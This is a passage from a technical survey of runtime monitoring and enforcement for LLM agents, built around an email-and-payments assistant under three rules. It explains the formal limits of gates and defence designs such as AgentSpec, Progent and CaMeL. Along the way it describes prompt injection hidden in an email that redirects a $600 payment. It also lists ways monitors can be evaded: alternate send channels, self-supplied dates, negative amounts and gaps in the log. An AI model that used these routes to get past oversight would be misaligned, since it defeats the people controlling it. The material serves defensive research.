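# Runtime monitoring and verification of LLM agents, including agents that modify themselves

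## What is checked when an LLM agent runs

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a tool such as an email client or a bank's payment interface, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Runtime monitoring means checking those actions while the agent works. Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that the agent, or some part of it, will follow a stated rule in every case the proof covers. Engineers first developed both practices for ordinary software and robots, before language models existed.

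Agents need a separate check because their tools can carry out actions that policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose tools run any call with well-formed arguments. The model is instructed to follow a written company policy, but the tools don't enforce it. If the model cancels a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through without an error.

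### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, send messages and pay bills, and the user asks it to pay the plumber's invoice and let the accountant know. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes to handle a request, and the same steps fit this assistant.

The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is one proposed action with its arguments, such as `read_email("invoice")`. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The next calls may be `transfer(plumber, 600)` and then an email to the accountant.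 The turn ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

The trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the results it received. It differs from the prompt, which may not contain the full history because a model accepts only a limited length of text. Codex, for example, replaces a conversation that passes a threshold with a shorter list of items that represents it. A component that has to add up a day's payments therefore cannot rely on the prompt and needs its own record.

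A monitor is any component that reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict on it. It can be placed at five points in the loop.

| Point | What a monitor can read there | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request, and text that tools bring in, such as the body of an email | Remove or flag hostile text before the model reads it |
| Reasoning | The model's working notes before it acts, where the provider exposes them | Stop the turn before any call |
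| Proposed action | The tool's name and the arguments: transfer, plumber, 600 | Allow, block or replace the call |
| Effect | What the tool returned and what changed: $600 has left the account | Reverse the action if it is reversible, or halt the agent |
| Finished session | The whole trace | Report, repair, tighten the rules for next time |

The agent's reasoning is harder to access than it appears from the table. In Codex's record, a reasoning item contains a short readable summary and an encrypted body. OpenAI's servers can decrypt the body, but a monitor run by anyone else can read only the summary.

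A monitor that checks proposed actions is a gate, and it is the last point at which a payment can be stopped. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example. When the model proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory, the harness pauses and passes the command to a user-written script. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns "deny", so the harness drops the call and shows the model the reason. For a milder command, the script returns nothing, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks because returning nothing does not count as approval. A language model can replace the script as the checker. Claude Code offers similar hooks when the user submits a prompt, after a tool has run, and at the end of a turn or session, though the session-end hook can only observe.

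A check covers only the actions that pass through it. Codex confines its own shell tool to certain folders and restricts the tool's network access, but these limits do not apply to third-party tools, which need their own safeguards.

### An assistant under three rules

The email and payments assistant comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, who puts it under a policy of three rules:

1. It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
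2. It never transfers more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Suppose the daily cap is $1,000 and the approved list contains only the accountant. Here is one trace that follows all three rules and one that breaks all of them.

| Step | Keeps the rules | Breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email` returns one invoice from the plumber, for $600 | `read_email` returns two invoices from the plumber, for $600 each |
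| 2 | `transfer(plumber, 600)` | `transfer(plumber, 600)` |
| 3 | `send_email(accountant, "Plumber paid, $600")` | `transfer(plumber, 600)`: the day's total is now $1,200 (rule 2) |
| 4 | The user revokes access | `send_email(plumber, …)`, with the user's passport number in the body (rule 1) |
| 5 | No further call | The user revokes access |
| 6 | | `send_email(accountant, "Both invoices paid")` (rule 3) |

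Every call in the right-hand column is well formed, and permissive tools would carry out all of them. The two transfers are identical, and the second is a violation only because of what happened before it. The last email's wording is harmless, and it breaks rule 3 only because of when it is sent. A monitor that checked each call in isolation would miss both violations.

Rule 1 is difficult in another way. A program can look up the recipient on a list and may recognise a passport number by its pattern, but a sentence about a tenant's pregnancy is also personal data and has no pattern to match. So Ray treats rules 2 and 3 as exactly checkable by code, while rule 1 depends on a judge, a learned model whose verdicts can be wrong.

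### Testing, proof, monitoring and enforcement

Four activities go under the name of checking an agent, and they support different claims.

Testing runs the agent on chosen tasks before release. A tester could give the assistant 200 batches of invoices and count the days on which some recipient got more than $1,000. If there were none, that would be evidence only about those batches and others like them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test covers one input, unlike a proof, which covers every input in a stated region.

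Verification by proof or exhaustive analysis aims at that wider coverage. In model checking, one of the main methods, an engineer writes a formal model of the system and a formal property. A model checker then goes through every behaviour the model allows and either confirms the property or, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains, returns a counterexample trace that leads to the violation. The result applies to the running system only as far as the model represents it accurately. The work also grows exponentially with the system's size and complexity. For that reason, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) presents checking at run time as a compromise.

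Monitoring that only reports is the more modest form of that compromise. The monitor receives events and flags violations but does not intervene, so the user learns of the $1,200 after the money has gone. Checking the trace against a formally written policy is called runtime verification. The name can mislead, because *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) notes that the method gives strong guarantees about the run that took place but cannot prove anything about paths the run did not take.

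In Cassar's account of enforcement, an enforcer sits between the system and the world and prevents violations by suppressing actions or inserting its own. It must be sound, meaning that the rule always holds when the enforcer is present, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a well-behaved system alone. A gate that refused every transfer would satisfy rule 2 but would not be transparent. Cassar uses the term runtime adaptation for monitors that let a violation occur and then limit the damage, for instance by freezing the account after the second payment. Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate.

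### Why attention moves from the model to its actions

It can be hard to prove once and for all that the language model never proposes a forbidden action, though such a proof would seem better than checking the agent as it runs. For a neural network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the output, the verifier must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that robustness verification, the best-studied case, is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a simple and common kind of artificial neuron. A method that always reaches an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

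The annual competition for these tools tests them on networks much smaller than large language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks whose largest network has 138 million parameters. One benchmark is meant to encourage tools to support transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its proposers cut layers and attention heads to keep the task manageable, so its two networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Tools have to verify that a small image keeps its label when no colour value changes by more than 1/255. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for one kind of proof against hidden backdoors at about ten million parameters. The competition includes larger networks, so the limit probably varies with the network and the property,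 but language models can have billions of parameters or more.

For the assistant, specifying what to verify may be a bigger obstacle than size. Verifying rule 1 requires a formula ψ for "contains personal data" and a region X that includes every email anyone might send, and no usable version of either exists.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that language models are stochastic, opaque and continually updated, which makes proof before deployment impractical. Randomness matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's steps depend on one another. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, a 50-step run would contain at least one error about 40 percent of the time. Koohestani notes that the agent's surroundings also change, so a proof made before deployment may no longer hold once the agent is deployed.

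Proofs about the code around the model are still possible. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may output anything and proves properties of the surrounding program. Rule 2 illustrates this approach. Let s be the sum already paid to a recipient today and c the cap. The gate allows a transfer of v only if s + v ≤ c, and then adds v to s. The day starts with s = 0, and each allowed transfer leaves s at or below c, so s never exceeds c, whatever calls the model proposes.

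The argument is short because it relies on the harness. Every payment must pass through the gate, the bank must transfer the same amount that the gate read, and the clock must be right. The gate must also finish with one transfer before it checks the next, because otherwise two calls could both pass when checked against the same total. The argument does not show that the plumber's invoice is genuine, or that the assistant has paid a bill when it tells its user it has.

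### Trading trust against utility

The gate for rule 2 is exact as long as those conditions hold, but a judge for rule 1 will make mistakes in both directions. Its miss rate is the share of violating actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that the gate stops or alters. Utility is how much of the permitted work the agent completes, usually measured as the share of harmless tasks it finishes. The trade-off between trust and utility is that a stricter setting of the same check lets fewer violations through but interferes with more legitimate work. For example, a gate that blocks every email has a miss rate of zero, but the assistant can't complete any task that requires sending one.

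*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) applied a fixed, rule-based check to 9,930 shell commands before execution. The check caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 percent of the valid ones. Invalid here means that the command would not work as written, which is a simpler matter than a breach of policy. If false alarms were independent, a task of ten valid commands would have only about a 35 percent chance of running without one. The false-alarm rate does not translate directly into lost tasks, however, because the agent may be able to rephrase a blocked command and carry on.

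Many published figures on this trade-off come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite whose first version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. The security cases use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email, hoping that the model will follow them. Code then checks the state of the environment to calculate three measures: benign utility (the share of user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack (the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects) and the targeted attack success rate (the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved). A weak agent may try to follow the injected instructions but fail to carry them out, so a low attack success rate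 does not by itself show that a defence is good. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

### Agents that change themselves

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a self-evolving agent can change from one task to the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term when an agent's own observations, actions, feedback or traces update something that it will use again and so change its later behaviour. The updated part may be the model's weights, a memory entry, a tool, a stored skill or a workflow. An agent that only looks things up in a fixed collection of documents falls outside the core of the definition. So does one that only keeps records, because storage counts only when the stored material feeds back into later action (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, 2026). An agent can still count as self-evolving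 if a person approves each change.

The assistant could become self-evolving just by writing a note to its memory. For example, after paying three of the plumber's invoices without trouble, it might note that invoices from this sender need no confirmation. This update in effect creates a new version of the agent, which pays the next invoice under the plumber's name without asking, whether or not the invoice is genuine. The cap in rule 2 still holds if the agent cannot rewrite the gate or its running totals. It is an open question whether test results from before the note still apply to the new version.

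## Which rules a runtime check can enforce

What a runtime check can enforce depends largely on whether the rule is a safety property or a liveness property. A $1,000 daily cap on payments is a safety property. When the payments assistant proposes a second $600 transfer to the plumber, the gate can calculate from the trace that the day's total would exceed the cap. The rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" is a liveness property. The gate can never determine from the trace that this rule has been broken, because the assistant could still send a missing confirmation later.

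### Safety and liveness

The definitions in general use come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, namely those that comply with the rule. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point:

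σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ means the first i steps of σ. A bad prefix is a beginning that no continuation can repair. For rule 2, the shortest bad prefix in the earlier example ends with the second transfer, because nothing the assistant does later changes the fact that it sent the plumber $1,200 that day. For rule 3, it ends with the first message after the user revokes access. A safety property cannot require something to happen at some unspecified time, so an assistant that does nothing follows all three rules.

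P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β for which αβ ∈ P. No finite trace can permanently violate such a rule. Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination and guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets an answer. The confirmation rule has the same form as guaranteed service.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, such as "pay every invoice eventually, and never pay anyone more than $1,000 in a day". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but not in P. Then P is the intersection of S and L. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in S but outside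 P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. This contradicts the choice of S.

The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some statement stays true at every step, as the earlier argument about the cap did. A liveness proof usually shows that some quantity, such as the number of unpaid invoices, keeps falling until the required event happens. A gate can help keep the safety statement true by blocking steps, but blocking steps doesn't make the required event happen.

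### When a finite trace settles the verdict

A monitor reads a finite trace of a run that may continue, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave monitors three verdicts. The verdict is true if every continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, false if no continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise.

| Rule | Can the verdict become false? | Can it become true? |
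|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than $1,000 in a day | Yes, at the transfer that passes the cap | No, as long as the assistant can still pay |
| The assistant eventually sends the accountant a summary | No | Yes, when it sends the summary |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No | No, as long as the assistant can still pay |
| A confirmation follows every payment within 24 hours | Yes, when the 24 hours run out | No, as long as the assistant can still pay |

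A rule is usually defined as monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that would settle the verdict as true or false. All safety properties are monitorable because, after any trace, either some continuation would violate the property or no violation is possible and the verdict is already true. The summary rule is also monitorable, although it is a liveness property. The confirmation rule is not, because a missing confirmation may still arrive and a new payment may still go unconfirmed. A monitor for that rule would report "unknown" for as long as the assistant ran.

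Real sessions end, and once the harness has closed one, no more events can arrive. A program can then check the complete trace for each payment's confirmation. The verdict is definite but comes too late to prevent a violation.

### Monitors that halt a run

Detecting a violation and preventing one are different problems. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

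Schneider derived three conditions from this limited knowledge. Whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor sees only one. The monitor must reject a run whose steps so far violate the rule, even if a later step would fix the violation, because the program might stop before taking that step. And the monitor must reject a violating run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

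Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can only halt the program, which does not stop time from passing. The 24-hour deadline for confirmations has the same problem once the payment has been made. If the rule counted steps instead and required the next call after a payment to be its confirmation, a gate could enforce it by refusing every other call. The assistant could still stop without confirming, but that would not break the rule. Basin and co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the assistant's case, the gate can only observe the passing of time and the user's revocation.

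Schneider's result also rests on assumptions about how engineers build the monitor. It needs enough memory to hold the state that the rule refers to. Its input must be correct and complete, and the program must not be able to alter it. The monitor must also recognise every way of performing the actions in the rule. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises all the ways of sending a message. An assistant with a command line could send data in a web request without calling `send_email`.

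### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can do more than halt the program. Their edit automaton can suppress an action, so that it has no outside effect, and insert actions of its own. This lets it hold back a questionable action and release it later.

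To enforce the confirmation rule, the automaton would hold a proposed payment in a buffer and let the assistant continue as if the money had been sent. When the assistant proposes the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If the assistant never proposes the confirmation, the bank never receives the payment. The output therefore always complies with the rule, and a run that already complied keeps the same actions in the same order, though later.

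Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. In a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The automaton can release its buffer each time the run so far complies. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the confirmation rule if one confirmation covers all the payments before it.

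The result changes if each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose the assistant pays invoices 1 and 2, confirms 1, pays 3, confirms 2, pays 4, confirms 3, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment, at least one is always unconfirmed. The run never reaches another compliant point, so the automaton would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about programs that must eventually close every resource they open, and conclude that edit automata can enforce such a rule only if there is a single resource. An automaton could still enforce the invoice rule if the rule's author accepted a different order of events, by releasing each payment together with its confirmation.

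A larger obstacle for agents is that the monitor can buffer only actions whose results the program doesn't need yet. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program sends an email and then acts on the reply. The monitor can't report the email as sent without sending it, because then no reply will come. If the confirmation in the assistant's case is a receipt from the bank, the receipt won't arrive while the payment is held back, and the monitor and the assistant will both wait forever. Holding actions back is more practical where the harness already has a place for them, such as a folder of draft emails or a queue of scheduled payments.

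### Gates before irreversible actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint from July 2026, Ray considers a gate that has no buffer. Other researchers have had little time to examine the paper's results. In its model, the gate sees the actions that have already taken effect and the action the agent now proposes. It must allow, block or replace the proposed action at once, and it can't undo an action it has allowed. It may also check a fixed set of yes-or-no predicates, such as "this recipient is on the approved list", and the theorem assumes their answers are always correct.

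Ray's first theorem applies to gates that are sound and transparent. A gate is transparent here if it lets each of the agent's proposals through unchanged and on time as long as the proposals form a compliant run. Under the theorem, such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate's memory model can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. The memory model is an automaton with a finite number of internal states, a fixed number of data registers and, where the rule needs them, counters for each recipient or other key.

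One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate runs alongside the agent and uses an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. When the agent proposes an action, the gate computes the state that the automaton would enter. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the automaton where it is. Otherwise, it allows the action and updates the state. The actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant run never leads to a bad state, so the gate never blocks an action in one.

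Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforced a policy that was not a safety property. Then some violating run x would have no bad prefix, which means that every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of some compliant run. If the actions of x are proposed one at a time, then at each step the gate has received exactly what it would have received in one of those compliant runs, so transparency forces it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of x and fails to enforce the policy. For the memory requirement, Ray runs the gate on a proposed sequence and rejects the sequence as soon as the gate does anything other than allow. This procedure accepts exactly the good prefixes, so the gate's own memory is enough to recognise them.

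The argument about x has a gap. The preprint defines a sound gate as one whose output never contains a bad prefix, but x has no bad prefix, so the gate is still sound by that definition. The contradiction follows if soundness requires the whole run to satisfy the policy, as Ligatti and colleagues define it. With that change, the theorem extends a result they proved for monitors that can only halt a program. Ray adds actions that carry data and a gate that can block one action and let the agent continue. The preprint also argues that replacing actions or making random choices doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

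The confirmation rule shows why a gate without a buffer is weaker than an edit automaton. When the assistant proposes its first payment, the gate must either block it, which may interrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed, or let the money go without knowing whether the confirmation will come. A developer can avoid this problem by requiring the user's approval before each payment instead. "No payment without earlier approval" is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by storing one approval per invoice. Unlike the confirmation rule, however, it doesn't ensure that the accountant ever hears about the payment.

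The theorem depends on the predicates being evaluated correctly. If a perfectly reliable test for personal data existed, rule 1 would be as enforceable as the other two. Ray separately treats the statistical question of what a gate can achieve when its judge makes mistakes.

### The daily cap as a counter automaton

Checking Rule 2 requires more memory than a single yes-or-no flag. Ray's automaton keeps a running sum, starting at zero, for each recipient on each day, and makes the same comparison as the gate described earlier. In this example, the assistant proposes six transfers.

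| Proposed transfer | Sum before | Check | Decision | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, plumber, $600 | 0 | 0 + 600 = 600 | Allow | 600 |
| Monday, electrician, $900 | 0 | 0 + 900 = 900 | Allow | 900 |
| Monday, plumber, $600 | 600 | 600 + 600 = 1,200 | Block | 600 |
| Monday, plumber, $400 | 600 | 600 + 400 = 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| Monday, plumber, $1 | 1,000 | 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 | Block | 1,000 |
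| Tuesday, plumber, $600 | 0 | 0 + 600 = 600 | Allow | 600 |

Blocked transfers don't change the sum, because the policy counts only money that has left the account. If the gate added the blocked $600, it would then refuse the $400 transfer, even though that payment keeps the day's total within the cap. The sums don't need to be reset at midnight, because Tuesday's payments have a new key. Ray estimates that the check takes modest computing time, because the time to find the right sum grows with the logarithm of the number of stored keys.

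The keys and amounts must come from a source that the assistant can't manipulate. If the assistant supplied the date, it could label a Monday payment as Tuesday's, so Ray has a trusted clock attach the day to each transfer. Amounts must not be negative, or a transfer of −$500 would allow an extra $500 in payments. If the key is an account number and the plumber has two accounts, the plumber can receive $2,000 a day even though the gate works as specified.

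### Checking the rules themselves

A developer who writes many rules will want to know whether each one can ever block anything, because a typo could produce a rule that no trace can break. The agent would then run without the intended protection.

Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Such counters and a finite list of instructions form a Minsky machine, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Ray converts any such machine into a rule. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the rule's memory executes one instruction of the machine, and reaching the "halt" instruction counts as a violation. The rule can therefore fire if and only if the machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. A gate could still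 enforce the rule, because it only has to execute one instruction for each tick.

The question becomes answerable if the counters can only go up, each test compares a single counter with a fixed number, and an action for one recipient never reads or changes another recipient's counters. Ray shows that a program can then determine whether a rule can fire, using memory that grows polynomially with the rule's length, although the time may grow exponentially. With the daily cap, for example, a sum's exact value no longer matters once it passes $1,000, so the analysis can treat all larger sums as $1,001. For whole-dollar amounts, that leaves 1,002 possible values. The analysis also needs to consider only one recipient and day, because the sums don't affect one another and a violation for any pair would look the same. Ray's code includes a script that compares the shortened counters with the full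 ones for caps of up to three. Ray describes it as a regression check, which is weaker than a machine-checked proof.

The restricted language covers rules 2 and 3, as well as rules that require a login before access or limit the number of calls. It leaves out some ordinary business rules, such as letting refunds restore room under the cap, which requires the sum to go down, and never refunding a customer more than they paid, which requires comparing two counters. A gate could enforce either rule, and a program might still be able to analyse a particular one, but Ray's guarantee for the restricted language wouldn't cover it.

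### What a single trace leaves out

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the trace, such as what the assistant would have written if it had read a different email. Suppose the assistant reads an email in which a tenant mentions that she is pregnant, and then tells the accountant "I'll pay the plumber on Tuesday". If the email had not mentioned the pregnancy, the assistant would have written "Monday". Neither version of the message contains personal data, but a person who knew the assistant's habits could infer the pregnancy from the day.

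Finding this leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Schneider showed that a rule against such information flow is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because whether a run complies depends on what happens in other runs. A monitor that observes one run at a time can't enforce it exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as that the assistant sends nothing after reading a private file. But that rule also blocks harmless messages and would make an email assistant nearly useless. Blocking can even create a leak, because if the gate stops a message only when the tenant is pregnant, the missing message reveals the secret. Blocking can't cause a violation of a safety property in this way, since removing runs from a compliant set always leaves a compliant set.

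Rules about intent, such as "pay only what the user asked for", raise a different difficulty because they depend on where a request came from. The call `transfer(plumber, 600)` is the same whether the user asked for it or an attacker hid the instruction in an email. Ray made a pair of cases from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks. Both cases in a pair had the same call and instruction text, but one listed the trusted user as the source and the other listed a tool's output. A monitor that reads only the call must score both cases the same, so it can do no better than chance. When the input included the source, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised case as riskier almost every time, with a score of 0.967 where 0.5 is chance. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.561, and one with half a billion parameters stayed at 0.5. Ray constructed these pairs for the test, so the scores don't show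 how often the judges would be right on real traces.

The harness can record the source of a text, and a rule that refers to that source can be a safety property. Recording which text led the model to propose the transfer is harder, because the model reads the user's request and the email together in one prompt. The agent's motive is even harder to record. Ferrando treats the language model as an opaque component, so a monitor can check its outputs but not its internal reasoning. If two assistants make the same calls for different reasons, a monitor that reads only those calls must give both the same verdict.

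Even for a rule about plain actions, a monitor may be unable to give a sound verdict when the log has gaps. Events may be missing because engineers connected the monitor incorrectly, because it samples events to save time, or because access controls hide some of them. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) surveys research on this problem. Some of the surveyed methods consider every event that could fill a gap and report all the verdicts that could result. Others use a probabilistic model of the system to estimate how likely the run is to have complied with the rule.

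The effect of a missing log event depends on the rule being checked. Take the daily cap, and suppose the log shows transfers of $600 and $300 to the plumber on the same day, with one event missing between them. The total is at least $900, but the missing event may be another transfer of any size, so the monitor can't determine whether the assistant has passed the cap. If the account balance shows that at most $50 left the account during the gap, the total is at most $950 and the assistant has kept the rule so far. Two logged transfers of $600 would break the cap whatever the missing event was, because another transfer can't lower the total. A gap can therefore hide a violation of the cap but can't cause a false alarm. It can do both under the rule that every payment needs earlier approval, because the missing event may be an unapproved payment or the approval for a logged one.

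A gate has to allow or block a payment before anyone can recover the missing event. To guarantee that the plumber stays under the cap, it must count the gap as the largest transfer it could contain, so it will block some payments that the rule allows.

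## Enforcing written rules on tool calls

A few lines of code can enforce one daily cap, but a company with dozens of rules also needs a language to write them in, a program that applies them to every call, and some assurance that the written rules match what the company intended. Existing designs differ mainly in what a rule can refer to: the current call, earlier calls, the user's task, or the origin of the data in the call.

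Suppose the user again asks the payments assistant to pay the plumber's invoice and tell the accountant. The inbox holds the plumber's invoice for $600 and an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send $600 to account 999. If the model follows both the user's request and the attacker's instruction, it proposes `transfer(plumber, 600)`, `transfer(999, 600)` and an email to the accountant. The gate for the daily cap would allow all three calls, because the cap applies to each recipient separately.

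### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. In their own example, an agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The same rule fits the assistant with one change:

```
rule @unknown_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_known_payee
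enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the assistant proposes a transfer, the harness pauses and runs `is_known_payee`, a Python function. The payment to the plumber goes ahead because the plumber is a known payee, but the user has to decide on the transfer to account 999, which is not. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or prompt the language model to reconsider, though the last option makes the outcome depend on the model again. The function receives the trace so far, so a developer could enforce the daily cap this way, but the function would have to compute the total itself.

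The design guarantees that the response follows whenever the trigger occurs and the conditions hold. The developer has to trust that the harness catches every transfer and that the function returns the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. For code, they used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Their published counts add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules never fired, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 cases, or 91 percent, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers then acted as the user who inspects flagged code, judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The result therefore depends partly on an expert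 reading each flagged program.

With a simulated household robot on SafeAgentBench, the rules reduced completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten hazard categories, but completed safe tasks also fell, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The code rules were based on the benchmark's own risk descriptions, so that result shows what well-fitted rules can do but is weaker evidence of how rules handle risks nobody had described.

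### Rules over earlier calls

Other designs put the history into the rule language itself. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval of that payee" becomes a formula:

□ ∀p. transfer(p) → ◆ approved(p)

The assistant may pay the plumber if the user has approved the plumber, and the monitor flags the transfer to account 999. Rule 3 of the assistant's policy is written □ ∀m. send(m) → ¬◆ revoked, where □ means "at every point in the trace" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Under this rule, the assistant may not send any message after a revocation.

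Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits to such formulas. For *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote a log in which a user consents to a data export at hour 0 and again at hour 50, and each consent lasts 24 hours. The log contains three export calls that are identical apart from their timing. An existing monitor called MonPoly accepts the calls at hours 12 and 60 and flags the one at hour 48.

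One engine, rather than a set of separate Python functions, handles the history for every rule, and other researchers can check that engine. A version of MonPoly called VeriMon has a machine-checked proof that its algorithm is correct. The proof covers the monitor's verdict on the trace it receives, but not the accuracy of that trace or the code that converts tool calls into predicates such as `approved(p)`.

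Agent-C applies temporal rules while the model is still generating a call. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), it translates the rules into logical constraints and uses a solver to steer the model towards a compliant call. In retail and airline tasks, conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task completion also rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, probably because it received a compliant alternative and not just a refusal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for full conformance as very low because it comes from two studies in narrow domains.

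### Permissions for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent may make only the calls its current task requires. For example, an assistant asked to pay one invoice should not be able to pay anyone else.

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes an initial policy that allows the assistant to search for the invoice and email the accountant. The gate blocks any call that matches no rule.
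2. After the assistant reads the invoice, the model proposes adding permission for `transfer(plumber, 600)`.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, finds that the new policy would allow a call that the old one did not. The change is an expansion, so it needs approval.
4. The hidden instruction may fool the model into proposing permission for `transfer(999, 600)`. This is another expansion, and the user can refuse it.

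Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically. No new call becomes allowed without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The solver has to look for any newly allowed call rather than compare the sizes of the old and new sets. Otherwise an attacker could swap permission to pay the plumber for permission to pay account 999 without making the set larger.

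The guarantee does not ensure that the initial policy is correct or that the approver reviews changes carefully. Developers can configure Progent to ask a person about each expansion, reject every expansion or accept every expansion. Rejecting them all would prevent the assistant from paying the plumber, while accepting them all would let a fooled model widen the policy. Removing a permission requires no approval, so an attacker may also persuade the model to remove one that the task needs. The assistant would then fail at the task but gain no new permissions.

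Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained utility on both, and that only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that the defence depends on a language model to filter out hostile instructions. The second objection concerns an update procedure in which an attacker had to get past two separate prompts. The solver check reduces the dependence on the model, because a fooled model can no longer expand the policy by itself.

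### Tracking where data came from

An agent with permission to pay a plumber could still send the money to an account that isn't the plumber's. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which addresses this by tracking each piece of data from its source to the tool call that uses it.

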